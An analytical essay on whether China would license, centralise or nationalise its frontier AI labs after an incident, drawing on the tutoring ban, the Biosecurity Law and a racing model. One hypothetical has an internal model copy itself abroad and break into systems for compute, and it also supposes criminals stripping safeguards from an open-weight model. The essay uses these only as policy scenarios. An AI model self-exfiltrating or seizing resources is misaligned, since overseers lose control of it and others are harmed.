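On 24 July 2021, the central offices of the Party and the government ordered an end to for-profit tutoring in school subjects for children in compulsory education, according to Cornell Policy Review's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*. Officials feared the industry's social harms and wanted to reduce pupils' workload, make education more affordable and give poorer children a fairer chance. The order continued several years of rules on the industry, and no single scandal seems to have triggered it.

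*China launches education industry reforms November 2021* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2021) reports that the order required tutoring companies to register as non-profit organisations by the end of the year, which in effect stopped them from listing or raising private capital for this business. Officials would license no new companies, and foreign investors could not hold shares in existing ones.

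The state thus destroyed the companies' business model but did not take them over. Some owners closed their companies, and others began selling something else. TAL Education, one of the largest, still trades in New York and had revenue of about $3 billion in the year to February 2026.

Workers bore much of the harm from the tutoring ban. Online job postings by tutoring-related firms fell 89% within four months, according to *Biting the hand that teaches*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues. Since the ban applied everywhere, they compared cities with many school-age children to cities with fewer, where the industry had been smaller. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (2025), their summary of the research, estimates that the policy eliminated over three million job openings in four months and reduced value-added tax revenue by at least 11 billion yuan in 18 months. These totals are rough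 calculations from the differences between cities. The ban also hurt arts and sports training, which the government had meant to encourage, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds of company.

The policy may not have achieved its aim. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a household survey and a measure of how strictly local officials enforced the rules, and finds that the policy increased both enrolment in private tutoring and what families spent on it. Parents still wanted their children to pass the same exams after the ban on companies.

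### Gene-edited babies and the Biosecurity Law

In 2018 a Chinese team led by He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as unsafe and unethical. China had no law that directly addressed embryo editing, according to *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, although several ministries had rules on related research. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two others of practising medicine without a licence, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*.

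New rules followed quickly. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (Zhang, 2026) describes a series of drafts in 2019, including one for a Biosecurity Law. After COVID-19 broke out, the legislature adopted the law in October 2020, only a year after receiving it. An amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned embryos. Scientists may still do research on genome editing within legal limits, as *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* explains.

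China introduced comprehensive regulations on pathogen laboratories in 2004, after the SARS epidemic and related laboratory infections and leaks. The Biosecurity Law later put these and many other rules under one national system, with the Party's top national security body in charge.

The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) is the closest Chinese precedent for restricting dangerous research by licence. The table compares its main provisions, as given in China Daily's official English text, with the nearest existing measures for frontier AI labs.

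| Subject | Biosecurity Law | Nearest measure for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | For high- and medium-risk research, only legally established organisations in China, with approval or filing; no individual may set up a pathogen laboratory | No licence needed to train a model |
| Dangerous projects | Health or agriculture authorities approve experiments with highly pathogenic microbes | No approval needed for training runs or internal use; labs must test and file a chatbot with the CAC before public launch |
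| Equipment | Buyers register listed equipment, and individuals may not own it | No duty to report how much compute a lab uses |
| Staff | Directors of high-level laboratories approve everyone who enters; police supervise security | Informal advice against travel to the United States |
| Inspection | Officials may enter, copy records, seal sites and seize equipment | Regulators can test a model before public launch |

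Private companies can qualify under the law because it requires a "legal person" rather than a state institution. One article covers companies whose plants handle pathogens. But companies lose the freedom to decide alone which experiments to run. Officials updated the approval procedure in 2025 in the *Administrative Measures for the Approval of Laboratory Activities* (Lexis China, 2025).

Zhang finds no severe incident involving medical biotechnology since 2020. The worst reported case was the smuggling of pregnant women's blood samples. This is encouraging but weak evidence that licensing works, because serious accidents are rare anyway and Zhang also criticises the system's lack of transparency. The drawbacks of licensing are harder to see than those of the tutoring ban, since they are mostly paperwork, delay and experiments that nobody starts.

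The law also claims sovereignty over China's human genetic resources, such as the blood samples, and anyone who wants to take these resources abroad needs the science ministry's approval. China has had rules on this since 1998, following worries about gene-collection projects with American researchers. The law protects people from dangerous research and also protects a national resource from foreigners, so *anquan* has the same double meaning in biology as in AI.

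Beijing also kept adding biosafety rules when it eased pressure on the platforms. Officials issued new measures on ethics review in 2023 and guidelines on genome editing in 2024. Rules against dangerous research may last longer than a campaign against rich companies, though the biosafety example doesn't refute the Carnegie Endowment's theory, which is about AI policy.

### What the cases suggest for AI labs

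If fear of catastrophic risk became the main motive, the Biosecurity Law would be the obvious model. Beijing could license a few labs, approve their largest training runs and vet the staff who handle model weights. This would centralise control even if ownership didn't change, because officials could stop a lab from building something. If fear of powerful companies were the main motive, Beijing's treatment of Ant suggests it would use fines, restructuring and a regulator with authority over the whole group. Under either approach, the state could also take small stakes in labs, like the voting stake its AI fund now holds in DeepSeek.

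The tutoring ban is a warning for labs that depend on one way of doing business. Beijing could, with little notice, forbid the release of open weights above a certain level and leave Z.ai or DeepSeek to find another source of income. The result might also be similar to that of the tutoring ban, because developers who wanted open models would keep using the copies they had already downloaded or turn to foreign ones.

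The cases also suggest that draft rules are worth watching. The central bank had been preparing its rules for groups like Ant since 2019, and the Biosecurity Law was already in draft when COVID-19 arrived. In both cases, a shock gave officials a reason to move fast with measures they had largely prepared. For AI, the measures now in preparation include the October export draft and the planned standard for agents.

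Beijing has so far treated the labs more mildly. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a podcast discussion from July 2026, the host Jordan Schneider says Chinese AI companies have faced nothing like what happened to Ma, Didi or the tutoring industry. Matt Sheehan partly disagrees, because companies delayed some models by three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. For models that are very good at hacking, he expects the CAC to add cyber tests to its existing ones. He also expects a staged release if capabilities jump suddenly, with government and critical infrastructure getting access first. A CAC campaign that July led MiniMax to add safeguards against malicious code, which was a small sign of the first change.

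Z.ai's own precautions before releasing GLM-5.3 in August resembled a staged release, but no regulator is known to have held the model back.

### Where the comparison fails

Beijing could do without the tutoring industry, since it wanted less tutoring and no foreign rival stood to gain from the ban. Ant mattered more to the economy, but state banks could do much of what it did. Frontier AI labs, by contrast, are strategic assets in a contest with the United States, and no state-owned lab is ready to replace them. Wang notes that the state designated AI a strategic technology in 2017 and has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* quotes an American assessment from July 2026 that Chinese models are "only months, not years" behind. A crackdown like the one on the platforms, which lasted more than two years, could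 widen that gap.

Rivalry therefore makes Beijing less likely to punish the labs in ways that slow them down, but it doesn't make Beijing leave them alone. According to the Carnegie Endowment, provincial officials have reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they might know state secrets. Officials guarded DeepSeek much as the Biosecurity Law protects genetic resources. This kind of control could become very tight even if officials had no fear of an accident.

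The contest also makes licensing delays more damaging for AI labs than for pathogen laboratories, because a frontier lab that waits six months for approval could lose its place among the world's best. Officials who wanted safety without delay might approve nearly everything, or license a few favoured labs and supply them with chips. The second choice would centralise the industry far more, and officials could defend it as both safer and faster.

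Licensing could give Beijing good control over who trains the most powerful models in China, because training a frontier model needs a large data centre, which inspectors can find about as easily as a high-security laboratory. But AI models are harder to contain than viruses after an open release, because licensing could not give Beijing the same control over who uses them.

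## Whether a dangerous incident would lead Beijing to centralise the labs

Beijing tightened its control of laboratories after SARS, and again after He Jiankui edited human embryos. An AI disaster in China would leave officials with a harder decision about whether private companies should build the most powerful models at all. There is a serious case for giving that decision to the state and reducing the number of labs. Whether Beijing would accept that case depends a good deal on the kind of disaster, because controlling the labs would fix only some weaknesses.

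### The case for fewer labs

Competition gives a lab a reason to cut corners, because it may lose customers to a rival if it spends three more months testing a model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls competition among Chinese AI companies brutal.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where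 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and disaster is now more likely by ε in those races, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

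More teams and more enmity increase this risk. A larger µ reduces it, because skill then matters more than recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2 and *e* = 1. The percentages show how the model behaves and are not estimates of real danger.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
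|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Chinese labs are probably closest to the last column, since they publish test results and often their models' weights. In that version, the leading team's safety level depends on how far ahead it is, so a team with a small lead can take few precautions. Leads in AI are often small and short-lived. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

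Fewer teams are safer except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Fewer teams are still better in most versions of the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A state that absorbed its labs could force them to merge.

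But Beijing can merge only Chinese labs. Suppose ten labs in the world could win the race and six of them are Chinese. Merging the six leaves five teams. With µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 and full information, the risk falls from 65% to 45%. But if the merger frightened the Americans so much that enmity doubled to 1, the risk would be 67%, slightly higher than before the merger. These numbers are again invented, but enmity and the number of teams matter almost equally in the model, so a merger that increases hostility can easily raise the risk it was meant to reduce.

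Other arguments for state control don't depend on the number of labs. One is that the state has more reason to be careful than a lab's owners do, at least when an accident would happen in China, because it has more to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the racing model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which implies that all of them suffer equally. But a lab's owners can lose little more than their company and their freedom, while the state has to deal with everything the accident destroys.

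The filing rules exempt research and internal use, so officials also know least about some of the systems that should worry them most. An accident would weaken the labs' best argument for being left alone, that they can judge the danger themselves. DeepSeek's release policy relies on a committee of its own staff. If a model the committee had approved helped someone black out a city, few officials would want to defend leaving the next decision to it.

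*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of an accident won't slow the labs without state intervention. A competitor facing a huge possible loss normally has good reason to wait, but if the winner gains a large advantage, waiting means coming second. In the paper's model, the players then keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. On this view, somebody with power over all the labs has to slow them down. But the same logic applies to governments, so a Chinese state that owned its labs might face just as much pressure to race Washington.

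### What would push Beijing further

In his essay on nationalisation, published in The Cairo Review in summer 2026, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures against its labs. The right-hand column of the table gives an assessment, based on public information, of how far each condition holds.

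| Triolo's condition | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable and resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters | No public case of a leading lab refusing |
| A major safety or political incident, such as serious cyber misuse, help with biological weapons, large-scale unrest or sensitive information beyond official control | Hackers have used Chinese models abroad; no known disaster at home |
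| War or acute crisis, including sanctions that threaten access to compute | Partly met by the American rule on overseas data centres |
| American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's | Partly met by Anthropic's Mythos |
| Beijing loses control over compute, for example because labs use offshore clusters, foreign clouds or foreign capital structures | Partly met by Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely heavily on overseas data centres |

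Triolo thinks the condition about American capabilities may be the most important. In June there were reports that America's National Security Agency was using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, which The Cairo Review calls unsurprising. A Chinese leader who believed those reports might well ask whether Chinese labs would help their own government in the same way. Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. They have therefore had little occasion to clash with the military as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in early 2026, when it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

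The American rule threatens the labs' supply of compute, but it also pushes them back towards data centres in China, where Beijing has more control. VOA reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies need American permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November and may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Washington cuts off the offshore clusters, Beijing will have less reason to worry about labs escaping its supervision, but more reason to allocate the remaining chips itself.

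Even if these conditions were fully met, Triolo expects Beijing to start with measures short of seizing a lab: tighter licensing, closer Party involvement, mandatory government access, controlled allocation of compute, partnerships with state companies or national labs, limits on overseas access to models, and direct instructions to managers. Formal nationalisation would follow only if these measures failed or one company became "both central and unmanageable".

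Events since the summer fit the milder part of his list. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The October export draft would put some of those limits into law. Beijing has not publicly moved to mandate access to unreleased models or ration compute, which would affect the labs far more.

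Triolo doubts that Beijing would seize the labs because it already has other ways to get what it wants. It can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, filing requirements, government purchasing and the supply of computing power to make a private lab behave like a national asset without buying it, which he calls "state steering". But some of the first steps he describes, such as controlled allocation of compute, already count as centralisation, so the essay is a good argument against absorption but a much weaker one against centralisation.

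The argument about existing powers also has a gap, because officials' threats to a lab's chips or contracts are useful only when they know what the lab is doing. Triolo lists "loss of visibility" among the triggers for tougher control in the United States, meaning that regulators learn too late about a training run or a jump in capability. He doesn't list it separately for China, presumably because he thinks the Chinese state starts with stronger supervision. It does for public chatbots, but it is doubtful that this supervision extends to models inside a lab.

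### An attack on the power grid

In a hypothetical attack, criminals remove the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model and use it to black out a provincial capital for two days in winter.

The province and the grid operator would first restore power under their emergency plans. Police and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would look for the attackers. Finding out which model they used might take weeks, because an open-weight model runs on the attackers' own machines and sends the lab no record of what they asked it. Once investigators had identified it, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would probably take the lead in dealing with the labs, since it already tests their models before launch. (Here and in the two cases that follow, the lead body is an inference from what each agency does now.)

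Within months, the CAC could summon the lab, suspend its services and add hacking tests to the filing requirements. The commerce ministry could drop the automatic licence for open weights from its draft export rules. Together these changes would let officials decide on each release of a powerful open model, centralising control without changing who owns the labs.

Officials would also have a definition of "powerful" ready. The October draft covers models that are trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the size threshold. Size would be a convenient threshold but a poor one, because a smaller model trained well in hacking could do more damage than a giant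 one without that training.

Absorbing the lab would do little, since the state can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Real events also suggest that Beijing would respond more mildly. Hackers have already used DeepSeek's model in attacks abroad, as Ding and Anderson reported, and the state did not take over any lab. A blackout in China would frighten officials more, but they still couldn't recall the downloaded copies.

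If the attackers had used an American model, the effect could be the opposite. Beijing would want better Chinese models to find flaws before the Americans did, so it would have a reason not to slow its labs down.

### A forged announcement by a leader

In one hypothetical incident, a video appears to show a Politburo member announcing limits on bank withdrawals. It spreads for three hours, crowds gather outside bank branches in several cities, and some people are hurt.

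Platforms would delete the video on the CAC's orders, and state media would broadcast a denial. Police would disperse the crowds and look for whoever posted the clip, while the MSS checked for foreign involvement. The CAC would almost certainly lead the regulatory response because the failure happened on platforms it supervises. It would probably start a campaign against unlabelled synthetic video and punish any platform that acted slowly. If the forger had used a Chinese video app, the CAC could suspend the app.

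All of these measures would regulate outputs and accounts. Triolo counts large-scale social instability among the incidents that could lead to stricter measures, and the Party would take such unrest seriously. But it would have little reason to control what DeepSeek trains, because that wouldn't stop the next forger. This kind of incident might therefore affect the frontier labs least, even though it would threaten the regime most directly.

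The exception is a company that owns both a platform and a lab, such as ByteDance. If its managers argued with the censors during public unrest, officials might decide that the company had become too powerful. As with Ant, they could then restructure the company and put the whole group under a regulator, which would tighten control of its AI lab too.

### An internal model that escapes

In the last case, a private lab uses an unreleased model to write code for its successor. The model copies itself to rented servers in another country and starts breaking into other companies' systems to get more computing power.

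The lab's engineers would probably notice first. They could stop the copy on their own machines but not the one abroad. Their managers would then have to decide whether to tell the government, which might close the company. If they waited and a foreign cloud operator found the copy, Beijing might hear about it from Washington through the new incident channel. China's leaders would then be angry about the secrecy as well as the accident.

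It is less clear who would take charge. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry share responsibility for the guidelines on AI agents, but none clearly supervises models that a lab keeps for its own use. The CAC would probably act first. If the damage were serious, the Party's top national security body would probably take over, because it oversees biosecurity.

Officials would order the lab to stop and ask the other labs what they were running internally, because the filing system doesn't record this. To get that information in future, they could license large training runs, give inspectors access to unreleased models and make incident reports compulsory. China already uses licences and inspections for dangerous biological research. These powers would also let officials block a model before a lab built it. Of the three incidents, this one is the most likely to cause real centralisation.

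An incident could also lead Beijing to absorb the lab, but probably only if the lab had hidden the AI system's escape or refused to shut the system down. Officials would then be unable to trust the lab's managers, and new rules would not solve that problem.

An accident would probably have to happen at a Chinese lab to lead Beijing to centralise the labs. China hasn't created a licensing system in response to this year's American incidents. State media treated American calls for a slowdown largely as a move in the rivalry between the two countries. China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An accident in Hangzhou or Beijing would be much harder to blame on Washington.

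### Objections to a single state project

Many arguments against centralisation apply mainly to its most extreme form, in which the state merges the country's best labs into one project. They are weaker against licensing, which leaves the labs separate.

The most familiar argument against centralising the labs is that a state lab would lose its best people and slow down. Triolo expects a nationalised lab to fall behind, even with plenty of state compute, if its researchers leave or if it starts working mainly for the officials above it. He notes that Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes, which suggests that Beijing sees the problem.

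Chinese researchers may have few places to go. Officials have already advised some of them not to visit the United States, and if the state absorbed every leading lab, nobody could leave for a domestic rival. But researchers could still work less hard or start a company in another field, and young researchers abroad could decide not to come home.

A better reply is that China's domestic chip industry still can't supply enough capacity for training. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If six labs each have too few chips for a very large run, one project with all the chips might go faster than any of them. This is probably the strongest non-safety argument for a merger. But the state could pool the chips without merging the companies, for example by letting the labs take turns on a national cluster.

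Absorbing the labs would also cost Beijing private investment. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) describes DeepSeek's autumn round, which Tencent backed, as one of the largest private rounds by any AI company. The reported total was well above the state AI fund's starting capital. The Wire China reports that Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, partly through credits for its own cloud. Taking over one of these start-ups would therefore hurt a much larger company, and investors in every other lab would worry that theirs was next. The state could replace the money, but it would have trouble replacing investors who can stop funding a project that isn't working.

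The ministries responsible for economic growth would object to anything that slowed the spread of AI. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to use large models throughout manufacturing, and the State Council's "AI+" plan set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Officials who have to meet those targets need a steady supply of good models and would have to explain any delay. If an accident led to a long pause, the NDRC and the industry ministry would side with the labs.

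However, the growth ministries care about growth, not private ownership. The Jamestown Foundation expects new national programmes that treat large models as a kind of operating system for the economy and public services. If the industry ministry ran such a programme, it might willingly bring several labs into it. The growth ministries are therefore likely to oppose a takeover led by the security agencies but could support one they led themselves.

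Secrecy is a more serious safety objection. In a single state project, managers who discovered a dangerous fault would report it to officials whose own careers depended on the project's success. People at each level would have a reason to soften the news before passing it up. There would be no rival lab to find the same fault or foreign customers to complain about it. A state also has more to lose by stopping a lab it owns, as it would with its stake in DeepSeek.

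Separate companies give outsiders more chances to learn the truth than a state project would. Hugging Face, for instance, publicly described how it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, and it had no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. Private labs also hide things, as Moonshot did if Anthropic's accusation about its users' queries is right. A state project could in theory have an independent inspector, but the inspector would answer to the same leadership as the project and would have little real independence if that leadership badly wanted the project to succeed.

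The last objection is that a centralised project would be a single point of failure. A thief would need to break into only one place to get China's best model, and one bad training decision could affect every system the state built on that model. Several labs using different methods are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Simple arithmetic favours centralising, though. If each of six labs has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 11%. A single project would have to be more than five times as dangerous as an ordinary lab to match that. Guards and inspectors would also have fewer sites to watch. But this calculation leaves out the severity of accidents. A project with all the labs' chips could have a much bigger accident, with no other strong lab in the country to help contain it. Centralising is therefore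 likely to reduce the number of accidents but make the worst one more serious.

### When absorption would be worth its cost

Absorbing the labs is worthwhile for Beijing only if the harm it prevents, beyond what other controls would prevent, outweighs the value of the capability lost. The comparison has to include controls Beijing could add without taking ownership, as well as those it already has. Otherwise it would attribute to absorption benefits that a licence could have delivered with less loss of capability.

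To illustrate with invented numbers, assume that a disaster caused by a Chinese lab would do 1,000 units of harm, and that slower progress in AI can be measured in the same units. Expected harm is the chance of a disaster over five years multiplied by 1,000.

| Policy (illustrative numbers) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Capability lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
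| Licences, inspections and state decisions on release | 2% | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Absorption | 1.5% | 15 | 30 | 45 |

Licensing looks like a better choice than absorption. It prevents 30 units of harm and costs 8, while absorption prevents 35 and costs 30. Absorption still looks worthwhile compared with the present rules, but moving to it from licensing would prevent only 5 more units of harm and cost another 22.

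Absorption becomes the better choice if a disaster would do more than 4,400 units of harm, because it reduces the chance of disaster by half a percentage point more than licensing does (0.5% of 4,400 is 22). People who think AI could kill a large part of humanity will therefore find absorption easier to justify than people who worry about blackouts will, even if they agree about everything else in the table.

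It also matters whether the accident happens before or after licensing. Suppose a licensed lab has a disaster. Officials might now put the risk under licensing at 5% instead of 2%, which raises its total cost to 58. If they still put the risk at a state lab at 1.5%, absorption would look better. They ought to doubt the 1.5% figure too, since the state's own inspectors would have missed the danger, but a government under pressure may blame the company before it blames its inspectors. On this reasoning, a first serious accident would probably lead to licensing, and absorption would become a real possibility after a second.

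How much lost capability would matter to Beijing also depends on the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If Beijing accepted that, it would care less about falling behind, and the table's figure of 30 units would be lower. An agreement with Washington to slow down would have a similar effect. But Chinese policy documents treat a lead in AI as something China has to win.

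No ministry is likely to fill in such a table, and officials have incentives that would bias their estimates. An accident is visible and somebody is blamed for it, but nobody can identify the models a lab would have invented if it hadn't been slowed down. This makes overreaction more likely in the weeks after a disaster. The Party may also count damage to its own authority as harm, so a disaster that killed few people but humiliated the leadership could lead to very tight control.

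### Forecasts

Writers who follow China have made several predictions about this, all without numerical probabilities. The Diplomat predicted in December 2024 that Beijing would intervene more as AI became more powerful, both to help its own labs and to slow American ones. The state's investment in DeepSeek and the October export draft support the general direction of that prediction, but it was vague enough to fit many outcomes. Jamestown Foundation predicted in October 2025 that the state would soon set more detailed targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents.

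In the Cairo Review, Triolo thinks China may be further from formally nationalising its labs than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to steering them in practice. The danger he sees in China is that the state will slowly add so many demands that talented people lose the freedom to experiment.

None of the three gives a probability or date for centralisation, or specifies how large an accident would change Beijing's mind. A forecast would have to treat licensing, compute and ownership separately, because a bet on whether Beijing will "nationalise" DeepSeek could resolve as "no" even if officials had taken over every important decision at the company.
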